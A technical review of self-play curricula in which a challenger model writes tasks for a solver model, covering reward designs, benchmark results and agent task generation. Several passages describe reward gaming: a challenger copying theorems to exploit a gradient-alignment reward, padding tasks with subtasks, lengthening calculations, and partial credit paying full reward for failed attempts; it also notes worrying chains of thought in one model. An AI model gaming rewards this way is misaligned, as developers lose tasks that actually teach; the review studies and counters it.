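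Regret doesn't solve this problem. PAIRED estimates regret by subtracting the solver's average result from the second solver's best. In eight coin flips, the second solver will almost certainly succeed at least once, while the solver averages about 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.5. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that even exact regret can fail, using a T-shaped maze. The goal is at one end of the crossbar, but the solver can't tell which. A correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so guessing averages 0, while a policy that knew the location would score 1. The regret therefore stays at 1, and the challenger keeps choosing these mazes over ordinary ones, where regret is at most 0.9 but the solver could still improve. The paper's solution is to fix the solver's behaviour in the high-regret mazes and then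 repeat the game on the rest.

The "tunnel-vision" challenger mostly produces long, tedious calculations. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If its accuracy rises to 99.5% per step, the challenger can bring the solve rate back to about 50% by doubling the number of steps. A solve-rate reward gives the longer calculation the same value as a problem that requires a new idea and is solved equally often.

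The challenger can earn reward for hard tasks unrelated to the developers' goal, because neither the solve rate nor regret reflects what they want the solver to learn. If they want a better programmer, a riddle about medieval heraldry that the solver answers correctly half the time earns as much as a programming problem it solves half the time.

Some systems add a second measure for such cases. *CasePlay* (2026), which generates medical questions from case reports, keeps Huang and colleagues' formula but also has the solver rate each question after seeing the intended answer and reasoning. This could catch some ambiguous questions, though it relies on the judgement of the model being trained. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) scores a task by multiplying the room left for improvement by the improvement observed during training. A task decided purely by chance would score close to zero, but scoring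 a task requires training on it first, and an unrelated task could still score well.

### Rewarding the direction of learning

The most direct way to tell whether new tasks are useful is to train the solver on them and see whether it gets better at what developers care about. An earlier method called SOAR trains a copy of the solver on each group of generated problems and tests the copy on reference problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the same benefit for individual tasks without training a copy.

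The estimate compares the gradient for a new task with the gradient for a reference problem. A model's loss on a correct solution is low when the model gives that solution a high probability, and the gradient describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so if the two gradients point in similar directions, a small training step on the new task should also lower the loss on the reference problem.

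For each task that the solver solves in some but not all of eight attempts, *CompassPlay* computes the gradient *g* on a verified solution. It then compares *g* with the gradient *g*<sub>ref</sub> on the reference solutions. The challenger's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$r = \frac{\langle g,\, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The inner product in the numerator would by itself estimate the benefit of a small step, but it also grows with the size of the task's gradient. For example, in a model with two weights and a reference gradient of (1, 0), a task with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, while a task with gradient (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 and a cosine of 1. In a one-run comparison,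 the cosine gave better results late in training, with 58.3% against 56.0% on coding and 48.1% against 45.2% on mathematics.

The reward changes with the solver because both gradients depend on the solver's current weights. But the solve rate still determines which tasks qualify, so the sampling error remains, and a task with a true solve rate of 5% will usually fail to qualify.

The choice of reference problems determines what counts as progress. In the main experiment, the challenger and solver shared a 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and trained on programming tasks in the style of *Absolute Zero*. The reference was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the challenger never saw. The comparison runs used 1 − *s* as the reward and were otherwise the same. Over the last quarter of training, averaged across three runs of each method, accuracy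 was as follows:

| | Coding | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver rewarded, challenger not (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Challenger paid 1 − *s* | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Challenger paid for alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The alignment reward led to higher scores on all eight benchmarks, by an average of 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The mathematics result is less certain because the standard deviation between runs was 2.9 points. It also isn't a pure test of transfer to a new subject. Although the solver trained only on programming tasks, the reward favoured tasks that affected the solver in a similar way to mathematics problems, and one of the five mathematics benchmarks comes from the same collection as the reference problems.

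In these runs, rewarding the challenger with 1 − *s* led to no better results on mathematics than giving it no reward. Only one run was unrewarded, but the comparison suggests that a difficulty reward can add very little outside the subject of the tasks.

### The cost of the extra signal

A solve-rate reward needs no computation beyond the solver's attempts, while the alignment reward also needs gradients. In *CompassPlay*, an average training step took 222 seconds instead of 163, and 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) instead of 71. This is about a third more computation, so comparing the methods after the same number of steps favours the alignment reward. With equal computation, most of its lead disappears:

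| GPU-hours | Coding, alignment | Coding, 1 − *s* | Mathematics, alignment | Mathematics, 1 − *s* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 49.1% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 39.3% |
| 40 | 53.2% | 55.0% | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| 60 | 57.2% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 46.9% |
| 69 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 48.8% | 48.1% |

The alignment runs kept improving after this, reaching 59.2% on coding and 50.6% on mathematics at 95 GPU-hours. The other runs stopped at 71 GPU-hours, so it's unclear whether they would have caught up.

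SOAR needs much more compute. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours because each step included 16 short training runs. The 256 problems in each step received only two to four different rewards, which gave the challenger little guidance about individual problems. The solver finished below its starting accuracy on both subjects, but this was a single run of a modified version, so the result is weak evidence about how well the original works.

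*CompassPlay* also tested the alignment reward on theorem proving, with Lean 4 as the proof checker. The challenger saw a theorem the solver had already proved and wrote a related one. The solver's proof of the original served as the reference. The easiest way to match the gradient of that proof is to write the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96% of the challenger's eligible theorems were near-copies of the originals. In an audit of an earlier iteration, 77.5% were identical except for names and spacing.

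The solution was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor that falls to zero as the new theorem's wording approaches the original's. Copying stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards. Compared with a challenger rewarded with 1 − *s*, one rewarded only for novelty led the solver to prove about 8 fewer target theorems on average, while one given the combined reward led it to prove about 14 more.

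With the combined reward, the solver needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove the same number of theorems as with 1 − *s* (2,787 instead of 4,652). After 150 iterations, it had proved only slightly more of the 3,323 target theorems with the combined reward (2,031) than with 1 − *s* (2,010). Each reward was tested in one run.

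## Whether the generated curriculum improves the solver in mathematics and code

The case for a challenger-solver loop combines three claims that each need different evidence: the tasks get harder, the solver improves on tasks from outside the loop, and the harder tasks cause that improvement.

The solve rate inside the loop can't show that the tasks are getting harder, because it can stay near one half whether the challenger and solver both improve or neither does. A better test is to freeze one solver, give it tasks from successive rounds, and check its answers against a source outside the loop. To test whether the curriculum improves the solver, researchers compare its scores on standard benchmarks before and after training.

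Testing the third claim requires control runs, because almost any practice at answering questions might help a language model. Separate runs would train the solver on a frozen challenger's tasks, random tasks and tasks written by people, using the same amount of computation. None of the experiments below includes all three controls.

### Learning from majority votes

R-Zero, an early system from August 2025, is a baseline for several later ones. Huang and colleagues start with two copies of a base model, a text predictor with no training as an assistant. In each iteration, they train the challenger for 5 steps against a frozen solver, then freeze the challenger and have it write 8,000 mathematics questions. The solver then trains for 15 steps on the questions where its answers to the same question agreed only moderately, using its most common answer to each as the pseudo-label.

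The experiments used two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and two OctoThinker models, which are versions of Meta's Llama with extra training. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. In the "untrained challenger" column, the solver practised on questions from a challenger that had not learned from the solver.

| Base model | Before training | Untrained challenger | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
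| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 27.76 | 28.20 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 37.80 | 38.23 | 38.52 |

All four models improved. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points: 1.78 from the untrained challenger's questions, 3.70 from the first iteration of challenger training, and 1.01 from the next two iterations combined. The OctoThinker models scored less than a point higher after the first iteration than they did with the untrained challenger's questions.

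This is decent evidence that training the challenger helped the Qwen models in the first iteration. It is weaker evidence for the later iterations, because Huang and colleagues report only one score per model with an untrained challenger. A solver that kept training on an untrained challenger's questions for three iterations might also have kept improving.

The starting score for Qwen3-4B-Base is uncertain. It is reported as 42.58, but the model's listed benchmark scores average 39.5. The higher average uses two scores from an appendix, where the model gets 87.79% instead of 72.56% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The gain is 6.5 points if the appendix scores are right, or 9.6 if the listed scores are.

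To check whether R-Zero's questions got harder, Huang and colleagues took 200 from each iteration and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The solver from the first iteration scored 59% on the first set, 53% on the second and 47% on the third. The base model scored 48%, 52.5% and 44%, so the second set was slightly easier for it than the first. The third set seems harder than the first, but Yu and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions got harder mainly by getting longer, without requiring deeper reasoning.

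The pseudo-labels also got worse as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues measured their accuracy twice, with different samples and different models supplying the reference answers. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Iteration | Mathematics score | Labels correct according to GPT-4o | Labels correct according to Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69% | 56.2% |
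| 3 | 49.07 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | not measured | 42.2% |

The solver was still improving in the third iteration, even though more than half of its labels were wrong when judged by Gemini's answers. Either Gemini made many mistakes, or the solver was learning something that doesn't depend much on correct answers, such as reasoning in steps and finishing with an answer in the expected form.

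In the fourth iteration, the score fell by 2.55 points but stayed above its starting value. Smaller models declined sooner. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one iteration, when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model peaked with about 49% correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors can't fully explain the decline, and suggest that training a model only on its own output may also make it less varied or amplify its biases. Scores were lower when the challenger and solver shared one set of weights, peaking at 47.31 after one iteration and dropping to 43.89 by the fourth.

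### Learning from a Python verifier

Absolute Zero, from May 2025, avoids the decay in label quality because Python supplies the answers. One model plays both roles. Zhao and colleagues build every task from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second item, the input is [7, 2, 5] and the output is 5. There are three kinds of task:

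- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 5.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that works. It doesn't have to be the original one, so [5, 1] is also correct.
- In induction, it sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs and has to write the program. Python then tests the program on the other half.

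The challenger writes the programs and inputs after being shown some of its earlier tasks and told to produce something different. Python rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. The process started from a single program that returns its input.

Zhao and colleagues tested the results on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks:

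| Base model | Coding before | Coding after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

The gains on mathematics grew with the size of the coder model and were much larger than the gains on coding, even though the solver had practised only on programs. However, some of the benchmarks are very small. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the 7B coder model improved from 6.7% to 20%, or from two correct answers to six.

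Zhao and colleagues also compared their 7B coder model with models trained on human-written problems. Their model had the highest combined average across mathematics and code, 50.4 against 48.6 for the next best. But models trained on human-written mathematics problems were better at mathematics, where the best averaged 45.8 and the coder model averaged 39.1.

These comparisons don't show that the challenger's learning caused the gains. The *CompassPlay* runs, which used tasks of this kind, suggest that rewarding the challenger for difficulty adds little on coding and nothing on mathematics.

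Zhao and colleagues also reported that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, which they called an "uh-oh moment", and they asked for more work on safety-aware training. The solver's reward depends only on the format of its response and the final answer, so it does not penalize such reasoning when the answer is right.

### Adding human examples or fixing the curriculum

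Two later systems were designed to make these loops more stable. R-Few, from December 2025, adds a small amount of human guidance to R-Zero. Yu and colleagues took 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions from the web, which gave them about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. The challenger receives zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question, and the solver trains on both the examples and the generated questions.

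The questions still got harder over time, but they stayed about the same length, unlike R-Zero's. The examples also gave some control over what the solver learned. When Yu and colleagues drew them from a single subject, the solver usually improved most in that subject.

The other system, *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026), changes the loop by training the challenger first and the solver afterwards. The challenger receives a document and a target solve rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, and has to write a question about the document that a fixed copy of the base model answers correctly at that rate. *DARC* then freezes the challenger, uses it to write a complete set of questions, and trains the solver on them from easy to hard. The solver in training receives only the question, while the pseudo-labels come from a majority vote by a copy of the solver that can also read the document.

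The next table gives average scores across nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning. It includes SPICE, a 2025 system whose challenger also writes questions from documents, and General-Reasoner, which was trained on all of WebInstruct without self-play.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
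| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE, as first reported | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| SPICE, rerun for *DARC* | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| DARC | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the larger model, R-Few and DARC did about as well as General-Reasoner. Small differences in this table don't mean much, because the two sets of results for SPICE differ by 1.2 and 1.5 points, which is more than the gap between several of the methods.

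It is also hard to tell how much of R-Few's gains come from self-play, because Yu and colleagues don't compare it with a solver trained on the same few thousand human examples without self-play. Some of the improvement may come directly from those examples. They did test a version without challenger training, which scored lower by 3.0 points in mathematics and 1.5 in general reasoning according to their table, but by 1.9 and 1.0 according to their text.

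### Whether the loop has to be live

DARC trains its challenger without feedback from the improving solver, yet its solver outperforms R-Zero's. Fan and colleagues argue that training the two in a loop is inherently unstable, because the challenger is always learning from a solver that is about to change.

In their simplified model, the solver's chance of success depends on its ability minus the question's difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal. Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the challenger's questions have a difficulty of 0.5. The solver answers about 38% of them correctly, so a reward that is highest at a 50% success rate pushes the challenger towards easier questions. If training then raises the solver's ability to 1, it answers about 62% of the old questions correctly, so the challenger should have made them harder rather than easier.

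This reversal happens only when the difficulty lies between the solver's old and new ability, and the challenger's next update can correct it. The argument therefore explains why difficulty might swing, but it doesn't prove that a live loop must fail. Fan and colleagues saw such swings when they reran R-Zero and tested each solver on every challenger's questions. For all the solvers, the fourth challenger's questions were easier than the third's, and the fifth's were harder again.

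Their other experiments are more informative about what the solver needs. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.1 | 27.9 |
| R-Zero | 61.1 | 32.2 |
| Predicting the text of the documents | 62.9 | 31.3 |
| DARC, with labels from votes without the document | 65.0 | 33.6 |
| DARC, with easy questions only | 65.3 | 32.7 |
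| DARC, with a general-purpose model as challenger | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written mathematics problems | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| DARC | 66.7 | 34.1 |

DARC raised the mathematics score by 13.6 points. The gain was still 12.2 points when the solver trained only on easy questions, and 12.4 when a general-purpose model wrote the questions. These results seriously weaken the claim that rising difficulty drives the improvement. The solver needed questions and reasonable answers, but it got most of the benefit without hard questions or a specially trained challenger. Training the base model to predict the documents' text also gave a higher mathematics score than R-Zero.

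The questions didn't need to be written for the solver being trained. When Fan and colleagues trained the 8B model on questions written for the 4B model, it scored 70.9 in mathematics, compared with 71.1 when it trained on questions from its own challenger.

So live co-evolution isn't necessary for gains of this size. It's still unclear whether it helps, because DARC differs from R-Zero not only in timing but also in having documents to draw on and a better source of labels. A clean test would keep the documents and the label source, and compare a frozen challenger with one that keeps learning as the solver improves.

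A fixed curriculum also stops being useful once the solver gets nearly all of its questions right. Even DARC's hardest questions are ones that the base model answers correctly about 20% of the time. A live challenger should have the advantage once the fixed questions become too easy, but R-Zero started to decline too early to show this. *R-Diverse* (2026) modifies the loop so that its questions exercise a wider range of skills. It reports gains over five iterations, which is still a short run, whereas R-Zero usually levels off or declines after three.

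### New ability or elicitation

A more basic objection is that these loops mostly elicit abilities the base model already had. A base model may be able to solve a problem but still fail it because it rambles, skips the reasoning or gives its answer in the wrong format. A few dozen training steps could fix this and raise its scores without teaching it any mathematics.

Some of R-Zero's results look like this. After OctoThinker-8B was trained on mathematics questions from an untrained challenger, its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects such as law and biology, rose from 20.21% to 41.46%. With a trained challenger, it scored 40.92%. The model can hardly have learned that much law and biology from mathematics questions.

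Zhao and colleagues cite transfer between subjects as evidence that reasoning improved more broadly. Absolute Zero raised the two 7B models' mathematics averages by 10.9 and 15.2 points, whereas six models trained on human-written coding problems gained only 0.65 on average. But four of those six started from an instruction-trained version of Qwen that scored 37.0 in mathematics, so there was probably less ability left to elicit. The other two started from the same coder model that Absolute Zero improved by 15.2 points, and they gained 3.6 and 4.6. That is a large difference, but transfer doesn't rule out elicitation, since the base model had presumably already seen plenty of mathematics.

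Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on labelled mathematics problems, with and without R-Zero training first. The model that started with R-Zero scored 2.35 points higher. Training on labelled problems should also elicit existing abilities, so the extra gain suggests that R-Zero added something else, although that model's longer training could also explain it. They also let the challenger write questions on any subject, partly out of concern that familiar mathematics formats might inflate the results. The 8B model did slightly better on all three general benchmarks than it had with mathematics questions alone. This addresses the concern about narrow training questions, but the gains could still come from eliciting abilities the model already had.

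A more direct test would give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves everything the trained model can solve, training has made the model more reliable but hasn't enabled it to solve new problems. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning with verifiers rarely takes a model beyond what it could already produce given many attempts. The headline results for R-Zero, Absolute Zero, R-Few and DARC can't show whether training enabled the solver to solve new problems, because they measure how often it is right and not which problems it can ever solve.

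One reason to expect self-play to elicit abilities the solver already has is that a filter that keeps only frontier tasks admits a task only if the solver has already succeeded at least once, so the solver always learns from answers it could already give. Chauhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by tracking specific mistakes in Qwen3-4B-Base as it trained on its own generated tasks. The filter kept tasks that the solver got right one to seven times out of eight.

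Some mistakes came from the model itself. For example, Python rounds 54.5 to 54 because ties go to the even number. The model rounded such ties away from zero in 61% of its answers. It also got Python's division of negative numbers wrong. When the correct answers came from running Python, the loop reduced both errors to between 4% and 19% of answers on the relevant test questions.

Chauhan and colleagues also planted a mistake by teaching the model to count from zero, so that it took "the third smallest" to mean the fourth. The model then made this mistake in at least 99% of its answers. For this experiment, a copy of the model without the mistake wrote the programs that produced the correct answers. The solver's answers almost never matched these, so the filter threw out nearly all the tasks that could have corrected the mistake. In one run of six rounds, the mistake barely changed.

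In another run, though, the solver started slowly but began to overcome the mistake after training on only eight tasks of this type. This suggests a possible answer to the elicitation objection. Practice on one set of problems might help the solver sometimes solve a problem it almost never got right before, and the filter would then admit that problem. Many such steps could take the solver well beyond what the base model can solve in practice. But this would require long runs that keep improving, and R-Zero's best run lasted three iterations.

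Even when the model corrects a mistake, it hasn't always gained a new ability. Another planted mistake made the model read "at most 7" as "less than 7". After three rounds with correct answers from the unaffected copy, it got 23% to 58% of the relevant test questions right, up from 5% or less. But in all four runs, it increasingly counted too many numbers when the limit wasn't in the list. For example, when asked how many of 3, 5 and 9 are at most 7, it might count the 9. The old misreading would have given the right answer to questions like this, but by the third round the model counted too many in 18% to 38% of its answers to them.

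## Generating tasks for agents that use tools, software and environments

An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a database. Its tasks depend on the environment it works in, unlike a mathematics question, which is complete once the challenger has written it down. Suppose the environment is an online shop and the challenger writes "return order #W000001". The solver can reach the goal only if the order exists in the starting state and the shop allows its return. The instruction also has to contain everything the solver needs to know, and a check has to distinguish a returned order from an exchanged one.

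If the order doesn't exist, the solver scores 0 despite doing nothing wrong (a false negative). If the check accepts an exchange, the solver scores 1 without following the instruction (a false positive). A challenger that has seen only the shop's opening page can't rule out either error. Most of the systems below therefore make the challenger act in the environment before it sets a task, as the earlier maze and robot-arm experiments did.

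### Tasks written as code

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, let the challenger try out the tools and then write a task in a format they call Code-as-Task. It has four parts:

- The instruction states the request in ordinary language.
- The verification function is a piece of code that inspects the solver's answer and the final state of the environment, and returns 1 or 0.
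- The example solution is a series of tool calls that should achieve the goal.
- The three failure cases are wrong outcomes that the verification function should reject.

A program runs these parts against each other and keeps the task only if the example solution passes and every failure case fails. The challenger was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When the filter required only a verification function that ran, 47.7% of its tasks passed. Also requiring a working example solution reduced this to 9.5%, and adding the failure cases reduced it to 5.2%.

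One of the researchers then labelled 50 of the solver's attempts by hand for each version of the filter. Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the number of false positives, because a check that accepts anything will also accept any example solution. If 50 of 1,000 tasks had such a check, and 5% of the other 950 came with a working solution, the filter would keep 50 worthless tasks and about 48 sound ones. The failure cases remove the worthless tasks, because a check that accepts anything also accepts the wrong outcomes. With them, the researcher found no false positives, although a sample of 50 can't exclude a true rate of up to about 6%.

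False negatives remained common. A typical faulty instruction was "Help me return one of my latest orders", which doesn't say which order. The example solution still passes because the challenger wrote both the solution and the check for the same order. Running the code therefore can't show that the solver lacks this information.

The challenger stayed fixed, so nothing in this system makes the tasks harder as the solver improves. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 800 tasks, made 12,000 attempts at them and trained on the successful ones. The table gives its success rates on existing test tasks. PAE is an earlier method in which the challenger writes instructions without exploring, and the same model judges the attempts.

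| Environment | Before training | PAE | Self-Challenging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Retail customer service | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline customer service | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average nearly doubled, but web browsing accounts for over 60% of the gain, and the trained model still failed almost every airline task. Zhou and colleagues add that the model mostly learned skills specific to each environment.

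The two methods' results were much closer when a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the attempts for the smaller model to imitate (32.2% for Self-Challenging and 30.1% for PAE). In that experiment, the smaller model imitated both failed and successful attempts, so its training did not use the verification functions. A reliable check seems to matter most when a model can learn only from its own attempts.

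### Bugs planted in real repositories

Working software makes it easier to guarantee a reachable goal. If the challenger breaks a program, the original code is a known solution. Self-play SWE-RL, the system of Wei and colleagues, trains one 32-billion-parameter model both to plant bugs in real code repositories and to repair them. The challenger gets a repository with its dependencies installed, but no instructions for running the tests. It has to work these out and then submit five files:

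| File | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Test script | Runs the tests that the challenger has selected |
| List of test files | Tells the system which files to restore before it grades a repair |
| Test parser | Converts the output into a pass or fail for each test |
| Bug patch | Changes the code so that some tests fail |
| Test-weakening patch | Removes or weakens tests that would expose the bug |

For example, the challenger might delete a calendar program's leap-year code, along with the test that 29 February 2024 is a valid date. The program then resembles real software with an unnoticed bug. The solver receives the broken repository and the reverse of the test-weakening patch, which shows the missing test and is the only description of the bug. The solver succeeds if all the specified tests pass after its repair.

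Before the solver sees the bug, the system checks that enough tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail once the bug is added, and that the weakened tests hide at least some of those failures. A challenger that must change several files could break one and make harmless edits to the rest, so the system also restores each file separately and rejects the bug unless every restoration makes at least one failing test pass. Finally, it deletes the repository's version history so the solver can't look up the original code there. These checks establish that the bug is real, but they don't rule out the theoretical strategies that would let a challenger keep earning rewards without teaching the solver anything.

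When a repair fails, the resulting code becomes the starting point for another task. For example, if the solver restores the leap-year rule but leaves out the exception for 1900, the next attempt starts from that incomplete rule. Such mistakes are more like those of human programmers than a missing block of code is. The system stops after one such step because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

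The challenger's instructions also mattered. When Wei and colleagues only asked for a bug, the challenger tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing these tasks with ones that reversed past changes to the repository worked best.

Over 150 training steps, the model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 problems are more complex. A comparison run used the same repositories and training settings, but with human-written or human-curated issue descriptions and tests. The self-play model stayed ahead on both benchmarks throughout training. This is surprising because the benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, and only the comparison model had been trained on such descriptions.

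The difficulty reward contributed very little. A challenger rewarded for any valid bug, whatever the solve rate, did almost as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single noisy solve rate gives the challenger too little information about what makes a bug hard.

Training only on repairs, with bugs saved from earlier self-play, was worse than the full loop. The researchers attribute this to the full loop's changing supply of bugs. But the full loop also trained the model to plant bugs, which requires understanding a repository and its tests. Although training only on planting bugs made the model worse, combining it with repairs could still help even if the supply of bugs didn't change. A clearer test would train the model on both jobs while giving the solver only old bugs to repair.

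Wei and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 2 percentage points for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, so the overall gain is well outside the noise, but small differences between versions of the system may not be. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on". The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems) rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

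These faults cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison, since both runs started from the same model and were evaluated on the same tests. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses different problems, also gives the comparison some support.

### Exploring first and rewarding partial progress

A code repository usually comes with tests, but a simulated household has none for a goal that the challenger has just invented. In October 2026, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, introduced a system that uses saved states of the environment instead. Unlike Self-Challenging, it also trains the challenger, in alternation with the solver. One task takes shape as follows:

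1. The challenger explores the environment and declares a task that it intends to carry out.
2. It carries out the task itself. Whenever it completes a meaningful part, it can record a subtask, and the system saves the state of the environment.
3. It writes the final instruction, and the system saves the final state.
4. The system resets the environment, and the solver attempts the task with only the instruction to guide it.

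The system grades the solver by comparing the changes it made with the changes in the saved states. The goal is reachable because the challenger has already reached it. In an early household task, the challenger put a spoon in a drawer. Later, it took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, recorded "Cool a plate" as a subtask and put the plate back. Joining steps this way produces longer tasks whose parts depend on each other.

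The solver earns 1 if it reaches the final state. Otherwise, it earns the fraction of the recorded subtasks that it completed at any point. This partial credit helps because every attempt in a group often fails on long tasks, and GRPO provides no learning signal when all rewards in a group are identical. With a true solve rate of 1%, all 16 attempts fail about 85% of the time. If one in ten failed attempts completes a single subtask and the rest complete none, a group of 16 failures has identical rewards only about 19% of the time.

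Liu, Belli and colleagues tested the system in a text-based household (ALFWorld), a text-based science environment (ScienceWorld) and a set of simulated applications (AppWorld). They adapted R-Zero to these environments by treating the most common final state as the correct one. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and a 30-billion-parameter model in AppWorld.

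| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Human-written tasks still worked better than self-play alone, though the gap in AppWorld was only 3 points. Using both worked best, but the combined runs included 200 steps of self-play before the human-written tasks, so some of the extra gain may come from longer training.

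To see which parts of the system helped, the researchers compared three versions in AppWorld. The solver's success rate was 29.5% when the challenger wrote tasks without exploring, 45.8% when it explored and demonstrated its tasks, and 59.7% when subtasks were added. Adding exploration and demonstrations also changed how the system decides whether the solver has succeeded, and adding subtasks changed both the tasks and the solver's reward. None of the three versions froze the challenger, so the experiment can't show how much the challenger's training contributes.

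Partial credit can also give a failed attempt the full reward. In one AppWorld example, the challenger recorded three subtasks: logging in to a music application, looking through the user's songs and creating a playlist. It then added four songs, which completed the task. A solver that completed the three subtasks but added no songs would fail the task and still earn the full reward of 1. The challenger has to record a subtask close to the end of the task for the reward to distinguish such an attempt from a successful one.

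The challenger's reward could also encourage it to add pointless steps. The reward combines R-Zero's difficulty formula, which gives at most 1, with 0.3 for each distinct subtask and 0.3 for each type of action. Four subtasks therefore earn the challenger 1.2, even if the solver always fails.

To check for this, Liu, Belli and colleagues traced backwards from the final state to find the steps that had contributed to it. In AppWorld, the subtask reward increased the share of contributing steps, and the challenger made fewer calls to the applications on average. Tasks became more connected during training, as the average number of segments in which a later step used an earlier result rose from 0.57 to 1.13 per task. They also became narrower, as the share involving several applications fell from 27% to 18%.

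### Whether tool calls measure difficulty

*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rewards the challenger directly for tasks on which the solver uses its tool, a Python interpreter. The tasks are mostly mathematical, and the solver can write code, read the output and continue reasoning. The challenger's reward has one term from R-Zero, which is highest when half of the solver's answers agree, and another proportional to the number of tool calls, up to four. A penalty for repetitive tasks is subtracted from their sum.

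The tasks became harder for a fixed solver, which passed 64.0% of them in the first iteration, 58.5% in the second and 51.0% in the third. Meanwhile, the average number of tool calls per task rose from 1.65 to 2.60. The rise in tool calls shows that the challenger learned to earn the tool reward, but it doesn't by itself explain why the tasks became harder, because the challenger was also earning a reward for uncertainty.

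The number of tool calls shows how active the solver is, but not necessarily how hard the task is. A request for four unrelated sums could produce four calls without being difficult, while a hard search problem might need only one well-designed program. The solver can also change the count by splitting one program into several. The cap prevents the challenger from gaining by demanding dozens of calls, but it doesn't distinguish useful calls from useless ones. Comparing the solver's results with and without the interpreter would be more informative, since a task that needs the tool should become much harder without it.

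The tool reward may still help the solver learn to use Python. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 58.2% on mathematics benchmarks with the full reward, and 48.7% when Xia and colleagues left out the tool reward. They take this difference as support for explicitly rewarding tool use.

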